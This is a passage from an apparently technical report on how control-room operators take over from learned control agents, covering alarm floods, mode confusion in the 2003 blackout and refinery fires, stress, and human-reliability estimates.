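The evidence on learning from the machine is mixed. Inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but once it was gone, almost none of the improvement remained after adjusting for differences between the doctors. Students in Manzey's capsule experiment improved at manual control when their aid only advised them, but not when it did the repairs. Yokkaichi's operators may therefore have learned more from six months of typing in the agent's recommendations than from the years of watching since. They could also use only the strategies they can carry out by hand, so one that depends on moving two valves at once is no help to an operator who can't do that.

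None of these studies measured the skills of grid or plant operators who work with learned agents. A company about to install an agent could measure them by testing its operators in a simulator without the agent, then repeating the test every year with different faults. It should score control and diagnosis separately, because an operator who still handles the valves well may no longer be able to work out what has gone wrong in the column.

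## Alarm floods

In a serious upset, even an operator who could diagnose the fault may miss the alarm that would show her the cause, because it can arrive among hundreds of others.

### What counts as a flood

An alarm is a call for an operator to act, so a message that a pump has started normally is not an alarm. Process plants mostly follow two documents on alarms: *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (ISA-18.2, 2016), from ISA, a society of automation engineers, and *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA 191, fourth edition, 2024), from EEMUA, an association of plant owners. ISA has started a third revision of its standard, and sellers of the standard disagree about whether the 2016 edition is still current.

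The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on both documents. It defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The table combines the 2021 document's figures with the EEMUA descriptions that US accident investigators quoted from an earlier edition.

| Alarms in ten minutes, for one operator | Meaning |
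|---|---|
| About 1 | Target for the long-term average |
| More than 10 | A flood begins |
| Fewer than 5 | The flood ends |
| 20 to 100, after an upset | "Hard to cope with" |
| More than 100, after an upset | "Definitely excessive"; the operator will probably stop using the alarms |

A target of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess the problem, act and see the process respond. The flood threshold of ten alarms in ten minutes is a convention, and the number an operator can handle varies with the plant and the person.

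### How one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

Pipes, heat exchangers and control loops connect the parts of a plant, so a fault in one part spreads to others. If a feed pump stops, the flow downstream falls, the next vessel empties, a furnace overheats and a column loses pressure. Each alarm depends only on one sensor's reading and its limit, so every consequence raises a separate alarm. Several sensors may also report the same consequence, and a reading that hovers around its limit can raise the same alarm repeatedly.

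Alarm floods can occur in a plant that is quiet on average. Process Online's *Alarming discoveries* describes a petrochemical plant that averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes over half a year but sometimes had more than 100 in ten minutes.

Acknowledging an alarm silences it without changing the process. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents that run a simulated chemical plant, argues that whoever responds must deal with the underlying condition rather than treat each alarm as a separate problem. To do that, the operator has to work out the cause while more alarms arrive.

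### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid hydrocarbons had built up behind a control valve that was shut, although the control system showed it as open. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

The operators had to find out that the valve was shut, but no screen gave them an overview of the process. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

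### Toledo, 2022

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reports 3,712 alarms in 12 hours at a console that one operator normally staffed. From 7.00 a.m. until the fire at 6.46 p.m., the rate fell below ten alarms in ten minutes only twice.

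The night shift took over at about 4.50 pm, nearly ten hours into the alarm flood. At 5.41 pm a drum in the crude oil unit was overfilling with naphtha, a flammable liquid, and a board operator opened a valve to send some of it to another part of the refinery. As a tower there filled, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms, which temporarily removed them from the active list. The naphtha overfilled the tower and flowed into a drum meant for fuel gas.

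The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm, a high-priority one, sounded at 6.10, but the board operators did not radio their colleagues outside until 6.17. In those seven minutes the console received 55 alarms. One operator told CSB that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in". So the crew had already taken over from most of the automatic controllers and also had to adjust those valves themselves.

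The most frequent alarm of the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the fuel gas drum from the part of the refinery that was overflowing. At 6.30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. It indicated where the liquid was coming from, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Workers outside drained naphtha from the drum to the ground, and the vapour ignited. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7.04, nearly 20 minutes after the fire started.

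The CSB concludes that the flood delayed and distracted the operators, and that closing the valve in time could have prevented the fire or made it less severe. The refinery also had no simulator for the crude unit, board operators often qualified with little experience of upsets, and managers had not effectively told them about a similar 2019 overflow. Even without the flood, an operator who had never heard of liquid reaching the fuel gas drum by this route might have misread the flow alarm.

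In most months of 2022 the console met the ISA-18.2 target of less than 1% of time in flood. One percent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant can meet the target even if a single flood overwhelms an operator for most of a shift. CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, and CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that ISA intends to do so. The refinery's new owner now analyses floods daily, according to CSB.

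### Reducing the number of alarms

Engineers usually start by removing alarms that need no action and stopping the rest from repeating. One way to prevent repeats is a deadband. An alarm with limit L and deadband h sounds when the reading reaches L and clears only when the reading falls below L − h. With a limit of 80% and a deadband of 5 points, a drum level that wobbles between 79% and 81% raises one alarm instead of dozens. A short delay before the alarm sounds has a similar effect, but it also delays alarms for real problems.

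Such basic work can greatly reduce the total number of alarms. Control Global's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms* reports a reduction of more than 95% at the Petromidia refinery. This figure is for a vendor's own project, and fewer nuisance alarms on calm days can lower the total substantially even if floods remain.

At Toledo, deadbands and delays would have made the evening more manageable, as CSB says, but they could not have ended the flood. Between 5.30 and 6.45 pm the console received 765 alarms from 203 different tags, which are mostly single measurements. Six alarms made up 47% of the total. If each of those six had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every ten minutes. Even one alarm per tag would have meant 27 every ten minutes, which is still a flood.

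The next step is to suppress alarms according to the state of the plant. When a pump is off, low flow behind it is normal, so the system can hold back the low-flow alarm until the pump restarts. The refinery already did some of this. Its new rules allow automatic suppression after a major event only if the alarms are irrelevant and hiding them cannot create a hazard. Suppression depends on accurate data about the plant's state. If the software wrongly registers a pump as stopped, it will hide an alarm that the operator needs.

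Engineers can also group alarms by cause, so that the operator sees one message instead of thirty. To find these groups, they look for alarms that regularly occur together, or test whether past changes in one reading help to predict another. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites work in which two alarms would have been enough to represent a flood that lasted three days. *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis* describes a way to find the first alarm in the chain. That alarm is a useful clue but may not be the one nearest the fault, because the reading from a sensitive instrument further along can cross its limit sooner.

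### Classifiers and language models

A learned classifier compares a developing flood with earlier floods whose causes engineers have identified. Manca and Fay (2024), in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, use convolutional kernels, which are short patterns that software slides along a record to find where they match. If the first few minutes resemble the start of a past compressor failure, the operator can check the compressor before the rest of the alarms arrive. The classifier needs examples, and the most dangerous floods are rare, so it should be able to return "no match" when a flood is unlike any in its records. A confident wrong match would encourage automation bias.

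Language models can explain alarms in plain language. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a small model used a structured description of a plant to write explanations of faults and the responses to them. The researchers read the explanations and found no invented equipment or faults. But the model was given the fault and the correct action, so the study did not test whether it could diagnose faults itself.

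*Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) tests diagnosis, though in telephone and data networks. Its software generates alarm storms with a known cause, so the researchers could count how often a method missed it. In 40 storms, a language model ranked the true cause first 24 times, second once and third never. A rule that used the severity label did better, partly because the generator always marks the root alarm as critical, which real systems may not do. Letting the model query a map of the network did not improve its answers.

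The results were far worse when the failed device raised no alarm. If a site loses power, it can't send alarms, and every alarm comes from working equipment that depended on it. In these cases, the language model and nearly all the other methods scored at or near zero because they chose among devices that had raised alarms. Only a method that traced the connections between devices found the cause. Faults in plants can also go unreported. At Milford Haven, the control system showed the shut valve as open, and an assistant that read only the alarm list would probably have missed the fault.

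Reduction percentages don't measure whether a filter delays or hides alarms that operators need, since a filter that hid every alarm would achieve a 100% reduction. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests replaying a month or a year of past alarms to see how a proposed change would have reduced the load. Engineers could use the same replay to count the needed alarms that operators would have received late or not at all.

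### A takeover request during a flood

A learned agent's request for a takeover calls for action, so it is an alarm too. It is likely to arrive during an alarm flood, because the upset that pushes the agent outside its training range also sets off the other alarms. On the benzene column, the operator has 23 minutes from the first warning. If she responded to the agent's request as slowly as the Toledo crew did to the fuel gas drum, she would have 16 minutes left.

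Giving the agent's request a higher priority may not help, since the Toledo alarm already had one. Showing the request in a separate place on the screen, with a distinct sound, would keep it out of the scrolling list. The agent could also send one message for the whole column, with the cause if known, the valves that need attention and the time left. An attention budget would limit how often the agent calls the operator, but a plant with several agents, such as Fadhili, would also need a way to combine requests that arrive together.

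The agent can also make an alarm flood worse. If it stops, the operator may suddenly have to control many valves (13 on the crude unit at Kawasaki), and each one she neglects can raise further alarms. If the agent saves energy by running the plant closer to its limits, a smaller disturbance can push the plant past them.

### A fault that the agent hides

The opposite problem is a fault that raises no alarm for hours because the agent compensates for it. Suppose an agent holds a reactor at 80°C by adjusting a cooling-water valve that is normally 40% open. The temperature alarm is at 85°C and the safety system trips the reactor at 90°C. Deposits begin to block the cooler, and to keep the temperature steady the agent has to open the valve by another half a percentage point every minute:

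v(t) = 40 + 0.5t

The valve is fully open after 120 minutes. Until then the temperature stays at 80°C. Afterwards the shortfall in cooling grows by half a point a minute. If each missing point heats the reactor by 0.02°C per minute, the temperature τ minutes after the valve reaches its limit is

T = 80 + 0.005τ²

It reaches the alarm after 32 more minutes and the trip after 45. For comparison, the table includes a reactor whose valve stays at 40%, so the shortfall starts immediately.

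| | Valve stays at 40% | Agent compensates |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature alarm | 32 minutes | 152 minutes |
| Trip | 45 minutes | 165 minutes |
| Time from alarm to trip | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Valve opening still available at the alarm | 60 points | None |

The agent has kept production going for two extra hours, which is valuable if someone uses them to find the fault. If nobody does, the operator gets the same 13 minutes as before but has lost the easiest remedy, which was to stop the rise by opening the valve from 40% to about 56%. The valve is now fully open, so she has to cut the feed or find another way to reduce the heat.

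A PID loop would hide the fault too, but an operator who knows the loop can find the evidence in one valve. A learned agent may spread the correction over several valves. If three valves were equally effective, each would have moved only 10 points after an hour, which is easy to overlook. A quiet alarm list is therefore weak evidence that a plant is healthy. It can also mean that the alarm software has failed, as it did before the 2003 blackout in North America.

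Engineers can put an alarm on the valve as well as on the temperature. An alarm set at 70% open would sound after 60 minutes, 105 minutes before the trip. The software could also estimate the time until the valve is fully open by dividing the remaining opening by its rate of change, here 30 / 0.5 = 60 minutes. *Pre-Warning for the Remaining Time to Alarm* applies the same idea to process readings approaching their limits.

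A fixed limit on the valve opening would cause false alarms on hot days, when the reactor needs more cooling. A better alarm compares the actual opening with the opening expected for the current feed and weather. Set to sound at a difference of 15 points, it gives a warning after 30 minutes. The expected value should come from plant records or a separate model, because the agent's simulator may contain the same error as the agent.

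The hidden fault also affects a planned takeover. Suppose the operator takes the valve for routine maintenance after 80 minutes, when it is 80% open. Bumpless transfer correctly leaves it there. The deposits keep growing but nobody opens the valve further, so the temperature alarm sounds half an hour later. She may think she has handled the reactor badly and give it back to the agent, which will then open the valve and hide the fault again. To prevent this, the display should show her, before she takes over, how far the agent has moved each valve in the past few hours.

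## Mode confusion

An operator who keeps up with every alarm and reading can still fail to take over because she is wrong about what is controlling the column.

### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine's controls do and what its displays mean. If an operator types 20 into a column's steam controller in manual mode, the valve opens to 20%. In automatic mode, the same entry sets a target of 20 tonnes of steam an hour, and the controller adjusts the valve to reach it.

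Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. Mode confusion is the underlying false belief about which controller is active or what it is doing. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces this confusion to misidentifying the mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and having trouble predicting what it will do.

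An airliner's flight computer can change modes by itself, for example when it reaches a programmed altitude, so a pilot, unlike the user of a word processor, can make a mode error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods illustrate the danger with a crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. In that phase of flight, doing so also starts a mode that idles the engines and ignores the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

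Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. 65% of the pilots did not disconnect the automatic throttle because they did not realise that it controlled the thrust. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said he was just following the procedure. A few of the pilots who had left the throttle connected could describe the mode settings correctly in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in time. The researchers designed the flight to provoke such problems, so the percentages don't show how often they occur in service.

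Mode confusion is a different problem from being out of the loop, because a pilot who is confused about the mode may still know the speed, height and heading exactly. Similarly, an operator who takes over only the benzene column's steam may know the exact pressure drop and still believe that she has disconnected the whole agent. Better process displays will not help her, since she already knows the correct readings.

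### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Both problems contributed to the blackout that spread from Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon's events at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the lines in northern Ohio, and at MISO, the regional coordinator responsible for overseeing them.

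MISO used a state estimator, software that reconciles raw measurements with a model of the grid to calculate voltages and flows. Its results fed a second program, which tested what would happen if a line failed. The estimator normally ran every five minutes. At about 12.15 pm it produced a result with too large an error, because the model included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the five-minute trigger while he fixed this. By 1.07 he had run both programs by hand and obtained good results, but he forgot to switch the trigger back on before he went to lunch.

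Staff discovered the mistake at about 2.40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had tripped at 2.02, but the model still listed it as in service. At 3.09 an engineer told the MISO operator that this line seemed to be the problem, and the operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. The engineer kept working on that assumption for 20 minutes, until the operator phoned PJM to check. The failure-testing program worked again at 3.41. Both tools were running fully automatically by 4.04, two minutes before the cascade began.

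The forgotten trigger explains only part of the delay. If the trigger had been on, the estimator would have failed within about five minutes of the 2.02 trip, and staff could have started looking for the cause then. If the search had taken the same 61 minutes, the failure tests would have been running again at about 3.08. FirstEnergy lost the first of three major lines at 3.05 and the second at 3.32, so MISO might have had time to warn it before the second loss. This is uncertain, because MISO's software did not automatically recognise the first loss as a line failure.

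At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. The rest of the control system mostly kept collecting valid measurements, and an operator who opened the right display could have found the tripped lines. The operators did not know they had to look, because a stalled alarm system shows no alarms, just like a working one when nothing is wrong. They also had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system and no wall map of the grid.

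The FirstEnergy operators trusted the lack of alarms more than reports from other people. At 2.32 the neighbouring utility AEP phoned to say that a line the two companies shared had tripped and reconnected. The operators had seen no sign of this and did not pursue it. AEP phoned again at 3.19 with confirmation from the site, and a FirstEnergy operator answered that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. By 3.41 three major lines had touched overgrown trees and failed. At 3.42 an operator told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating".

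The computer staff had known for an hour that something was wrong, but not that it involved the alarms. They had received automatic messages when the main server failed at 2.41 and its backup at 2.54. They restarted the main server at 3.08, and its diagnostics showed every program running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. None of them asked the operators whether the alarms were working again.

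| Who | What they believed | What was true | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISO analyst | The estimator was running every five minutes | Its trigger was off | 1.07 to about 2.40 |
| MISO operator | The Stuart-Atlanta line was in service | It had tripped at 2.02 | 3.09 to about 3.29 |
| FirstEnergy operators | No alarms meant no trouble | The alarm software had stalled | 2.14 to 3.42 |
| FirstEnergy computer staff | The restart had fixed everything | The alarm software was still frozen | 3.08 to 3.42 |

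The failed servers also ran automatic generation control, which adjusts power stations to match demand. FirstEnergy's main system was not doing this from 2.54 to 3.08 or from 3.46 to 3.59, although a backup controller took over for nine minutes from 3.00. The Task Force found no harm from this gap, and could not establish how anyone had noticed it. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid value as a flat line, and there is no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines.

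NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) holds the operators partly responsible because they went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm and did not suspect a fault. That judgment is fair, particularly after AEP's second call, but incomplete. People are bad at noticing that something has stopped happening, and the operators' company had given them no tool to help them notice.

Mode confusion was only one cause of the blackout. Trees near the power lines were far too tall, and FirstEnergy did not routinely test what the next failure would do. Knowing the true state of the system would still have helped a great deal. The Task Force modelled cutting off 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 3.41, and concluded that this would have prevented the later line failure that set off the cascade.

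### Toledo again

Some of the same confusions appear in the events that led to the alarm flood and fire at the Toledo refinery. According to CSB, at 7.11 pm the evening before, a board operator reduced the opening of a valve that drained water from a drum, from 54% to 36%, to send more water to another unit. The valve was in manual, so it stayed at 36% as the drum filled. A level controller in automatic would have opened it again. The water rose for more than four hours. An alarm sounded at 10.40 and the operator acknowledged it. At about 11.45 water began to spill into the naphtha, which started the chain of upsets that shut down a downstream unit the next morning.

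Nobody was controlling the level, but this is not a proven mode error, because CSB does not say that the operator forgot the valve was in manual. The gauge made matters worse. Engineers had replaced the level instrument during a maintenance shutdown that summer, and the drum now overflowed at a reading of 69% instead of 100%, but nobody had told the operators. At the 10.40 alarm the gauge read 60%, which would have left plenty of room on the old scale.

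The next day, staff described the gas plant as "in bypass". They had opened the line around it but left its gas inlet open too, so gas flowed both ways and a path to the fuel gas drum remained. Naphtha later flowed along that path. A mode label is reliable only if it matches the valve positions, and this one wrongly suggested that the plant was isolated.

### What a learned agent adds

A learned agent adds a layer of control above a plant's loops. For example, the agent on the benzene column might send a target for the steam flow, and a conventional loop would move the valve to reach it. The agent can be off, advising or acting, and the loop can be in manual or automatic.

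| Agent | Steam loop | What happens | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Manual | The operator sets the valve | Nobody controls the column if she thinks the loop is in automatic |
| Off | Automatic | The loop holds the last target | Nobody adjusts the target if she thinks the agent is acting |
| Advising | Manual | The operator sets the valve and may use the advice | Nobody controls the column if she thinks the agent is acting |
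| Advising | Automatic | The loop holds the operator's target | Nobody adjusts the target if she thinks the agent is acting |
| Acting | Manual | The agent's targets do not reach the valve | Nobody controls the steam unless the operator does |
| Acting | Automatic | The loop follows the agent's target | Two parties control the steam if the operator also enters targets |

In the fifth combination, which is the most dangerous, the screen correctly shows that the agent is acting, but the valve stays where somebody last left it. The agent may respond to the missing steam by moving the reflux, so the column drifts in a way that neither the operator nor the agent's designers intended. In the last combination, the operator enters a lower steam target, the agent replaces it a minute later, and she may conclude that the loop is faulty.

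Some agents move valves directly, as at Yokkaichi. If engineers leave a conventional control loop in automatic mode on the same valve, the agent and the loop can send it conflicting commands without any human involvement.

The table covers a single loop. With one agent and n loops that operators can switch separately, the number of combinations is

3 × 2ⁿ

With 13 loops, the number of valves the agent at Kawasaki controls, there are 24,576 possible combinations of modes. Most of them would never occur, but an operator who takes over four or five valves in a hurry creates one that nobody has tested. A plant with several agents has even more combinations.

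### Changes that no label shows

The flight computer at least displayed the name of its new mode before the Bangalore crash. A learned agent can change its behaviour while the screen goes on showing "acting". If engineers retrain it, the old policy π₁ and the new policy π₂ may respond differently to the same readings s:

π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)

Suppose the old version of an agent responded to cool lower trays by adding steam, and the new version responds by reducing reflux. An operator used to the old version will see that the steam hasn't increased and may stop an agent that is working correctly. She may also dismiss a real fault as normal behavior for the new version. The Toledo gauge was a similar case involving a single number, and the operators were probably still unaware of the change six weeks later.

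When an agent is retrained, the company knows the date of the change. It can show the version on the screen, run both versions on last month's readings, and tell each shift where the versions' actions differed most. It can do none of this when the same agent drifts into an unfamiliar operating region. An engineer would say that the mode is the same because the weights are unchanged, but for the operator it might as well be a new mode, because what she has learned about the agent no longer predicts what it will do. Nothing switches when the benzene content of the feed passes 60%, so no warning lamp lights unless designers have built a separate check for it.

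### Remedies and their evidence

A display that always shows the mode does not ensure that operators know it. Airliners already have one, and most of the 20 pilots still missed what controlled their thrust. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it. More elaborate displays have had mixed results too. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed tests of a leading framework for showing people what an automated agent is doing. Task performance sometimes improved as predicted. Of the studies that measured situation awareness, one found small gains and another found none. All of these studies used military tasks, so they are weak evidence either way about control rooms.

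Hiding the automation makes mode confusion worse. Skraaning and colleagues describe how the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX deliberately hid one automatic flight-control function from pilots, and treat the aircraft's two fatal crashes as a failure of that approach. A plant display could reasonably show the name of the controller beside each value it controls, so that the operator sees "steam: agent" and the steam flow together. It should also format values differently in different modes. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit display on which a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as a descent angle of 2.5 degrees.

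The case for a remedy is stronger for silent failures, because the blackout shows what was missing. A test alarm every few minutes, with a separate timer that sounds if the test doesn't arrive, would have exposed FirstEnergy's fault by about 2.20. The test has to reach the operator's screen, because a check that the program was running would have passed, as the diagnostics did at 3.08.

None of these sources reports an experiment on spoken confirmation, but the blackout offers some evidence. If the computer staff had asked "are your alarms back?" at 3.08, they could have saved 34 minutes. At MISO, somebody asked the operator about the right transmission line, but the operator answered from belief without checking, which delayed the engineer by another 20 minutes. The phone call to PJM settled the matter. Confirmation seems to work when the person answering has to check an independent source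 first. "I have the steam" is a weak confirmation on its own. Adding "the controller shows manual, and the valve moved when I moved it" would catch most of the errors in the table.

Sarter and Woods also recommend having fewer modes, but concede that customers' demands and the pursuit of efficiency lead designers to add them. Their evidence is indirect. Pilots with less experience of the automation tended to use one familiar mode for everything, even where another would have worked better, so they did not benefit from some of the flexibility. A plant could prevent the situation in the worst row of the table by making the agent switch from acting to advising whenever an operator puts one of its loops in manual. However, an operator who wanted to control one valve would then have to look after all 13. The switch would also be a mode change that the operator did not ask for, like the one at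 Bangalore, so the plant would need to signal it with a sound as well as a label.

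## Stress and the time a takeover needs

Even an operator who knows exactly what is controlling the column needs time to bring it back to normal operation, and stress affects how well she uses that time.

### What stress does to an operator

The word "stress" covers several conditions that need different remedies. Time pressure means having less time than the task seems to need. Workload is the amount there is to do, and it can be high without any deadline. Threat is the prospect of harm, to colleagues outside or to the operator's own job. Fatigue, from lost sleep or a long shift, reduces what the operator can do. On the benzene column at 2.12 in the morning, an earlier warning would ease the time pressure, and a colleague could reduce the operator's workload by taking over her other unit, but neither would make her less tired.

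Under stress, people tend to attend to fewer things, consider fewer options and fall back on responses they have practised. Narrowed attention is the best supported of these effects, because researchers can give people a main task and a side task and measure which one they do worse on. It can help an operator ignore irrelevant alarms, but it does harm if she watches only the column's temperature and misses the rising pressure drop.

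The evidence on how stress affects the options people consider is weaker for professionals. Much of it comes from volunteers choosing from a list under time pressure, whereas an experienced operator may go straight to one familiar remedy even when calm.

The return to practised responses is hard to test because it matters most in real danger. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) cites an older handbook's warning that data on extreme stress are scarce because such research is difficult and raises ethical problems. Accident investigations provide some evidence. The National Academies describe the 1989 crash of Air Ontario Flight 363, after which a human factors study concluded that time pressure and other stressors quite likely led the pilots to make fatal decisions about ice on the wings. Investigators can seldom be more certain,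 because they cannot repeat the takeoff with calm pilots. If the effect is real, it is a problem for plants with learned agents, where the operator's most practised response is to leave the agent alone.

### A time budget for an overloaded line

A takeover has five steps. The operator notices the warning, understands the problem, decides what to do and acts, and then the process takes time to respond. Let D be the time from the warning to the damage and w the time the process needs to respond. The time budget B is what remains for the operator:

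B = D − w

The takeover works only if noticing, understanding, deciding and acting together take no longer than B.

Suppose a transmission line can carry 500 megawatts indefinitely. A neighbouring line fails and the flow jumps to 560 megawatts. The line can carry the excess for 15 minutes before the heat makes it sag too close to the trees. The operator can reduce the flow by moving production from one power station to another. Only 40% of the production she moves comes off this line, because the rest was flowing along other routes, so she has to move 60 / 0.4 = 150 megawatts. If the stations can change their output by 15 megawatts a minute, this takes ten minutes.

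| Step | Minutes if she works out a remedy | Minutes if she has a plan ready |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 | 1 |
| Understanding | 3 | 1 |
| Deciding | 6 | 1 |
| Acting | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for the power stations | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 15 |

The figures are invented, but the six minutes for deciding include a five-minute calculation. Five minutes is the upper limit in a scenario from *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026). Waiting for the power stations takes the most time and leaves the operator only five minutes, all of which the calculation would use. With a plan ready, she finishes exactly on time, provided that someone at the power station answers the phone at once.

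The time available also depends on the remedy. If the operator could relieve the line by switching another one, the effect would be almost immediate, so she would have nearly the full 15 minutes, enough for her 12 minutes of work. A warning 35 minutes ahead, the target in some competitions for grid agents, would leave enough time for either remedy.

Stress can lengthen every step of a takeover except the power stations' response. It can also make the operator hurry and choose the wrong station. She might discover the mistake only when the flow fails to drop. By then she has lost several minutes and has to start another ten-minute wait.

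### Turning time and stress into error probabilities

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to fail at a task, so that they can include human error in a plant's risk calculations. SPAR-H is a simple method that the US nuclear industry and its regulator use. It starts with a base error probability P₀ of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies this by a factor for each of eight conditions, which are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes:

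P = P₀ · m₁ · m₂ · … · m₈

A guide from the regulator, NRC, adds a step for errors that depend on one another and a minimum value for the result.

Boring and Blackman trace the multipliers for time to THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates. With every other condition normal, they give these probabilities of a wrong diagnosis:

| Available time | Matching time in THERP | Multiplier | Probability of error |
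|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 minute | None | 1 |
| Barely adequate | 20 minutes | 10 | 0.1 |
| Nominal | 30 minutes | 1 | 0.01 |
| Extra | 1 hour | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expansive | 1 day | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

High stress doubles the probability of a wrong diagnosis, and extreme stress multiplies it by five. The base probability is 0.01, and barely adequate time multiplies it by 10, so an operator with barely adequate time and extreme stress has a 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5 chance of getting the diagnosis wrong. With nominal time, the chance would be 0.05.

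Ten extra minutes would thus prevent nine errors in ten. The 23 minutes on the benzene column fall between two rows, so even before counting stress, the estimated error probability could be from 0.1 to nearly 0.01. The overloaded line fits the table even less well, because it sags in 15 minutes, half the time in the 0.01 row. An analyst could call five minutes "nominal" if the task needs only five, but THERP gives 0.01 for half an hour.

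The multipliers for stress are also uncertain. THERP puts the chance of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress at 0.25, whereas SPAR-H's multiplier gives 0.05. SPAR-H's developers chose the lower figure as a balance between giving operators credit and acknowledging the risk. They used expert judgement where they found no suitable data, and according to the method's documentation, the factors may not be independent and may not combine by multiplication.

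NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared the predictions of SPAR-H and other methods with the performance of real crews in the Halden simulator. Two teams applied SPAR-H to the same scenarios and got different results. One was too optimistic about the hardest actions, partly because it treated following a procedure as pure action, with a base error probability of 0.001, when the crews had to keep interpreting the situation as they worked through the procedures. One team also classified misleading instruments as complexity, which can multiply the error probability by at most 5, while the other classified them as a fault in the displays, which can multiply it by 50. The method's guidance gave grounds for both choices.

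Methods that rely more heavily on time can overestimate the chance of failure. PANAME, a French method, predicted that failure was certain in part of one scenario because its assumptions about the time available for diagnosis were wrong.

In *Human Error Data Collection and Comparison with Predictions by SPAR‐H*, Liu and Li (2014) found more errors in a simplified simulated task than SPAR-H predicted, and found that available time affected errors through time pressure. This suggests that an analyst who applies one multiplier for short time and another for the stress it causes may count the same effect twice. Double counting should make SPAR-H predict too many errors, so some other part of the method must have been too optimistic for this task.

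NRC has since developed another method, IDHEAS-ECA, and paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to review the basis for its formula. For a takeover from a learned agent, multipliers of this kind can help engineers compare designs, for example to see whether an earlier warning would do more good than a clearer display, but they are too uncertain to support a claim that operators will succeed 95% of the time.

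### Decision aids after a night without sleep

Another experiment in the space-capsule simulator tested how tired people use an automated aid. Thirty-two engineering students worked in the simulator twice, a week apart. One session ran from 10 am to 2 pm and the other from 4 to 8 am, when the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half the students had the aid that only diagnosed faults, and the others had the one that also repaired them. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was the daytime session for half the students and the night session for the rest.

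| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students checked more and were misled less often, although the researchers had thought they might check less. The students may have known they were impaired and taken more care to compensate. SPAR-H multiplies the error rate by five for "degraded fitness", so it would have wrongly predicted more errors here.

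This extra care came with more reported effort at night, and the students' responses to a side task slowed as the session went on, which is consistent with saving their attention for the main task. When the aids were switched off for the last 40 minutes, students who had used the more automated aid had more trouble working by hand at night than by day, while those whose aid had only diagnosed faults showed no such difference. A tired operator may therefore be good at spotting an agent's mistake but slower to control the column after taking over.

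With only 16 students in each group, the drop from seven errors to one is an uncertain measure of the effect. As in the earlier experiments, an alarm announced every fault, so the experiment did not test whether tired people notice a fault without one. Other research on sleep loss is less encouraging. Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes an experiment at Washington State University suggesting that tired people find it harder to adapt to the unexpected. Piechowski (2024) found that sleep loss made people worse at docking a simulated spacecraft by hand, partly because their attention lapsed. Motivation may have helped them compensate at the easier levels, but an operator on a fourth consecutive night shift is probably less motivated than a participant in a novel experiment.

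### Takeovers at the wheel

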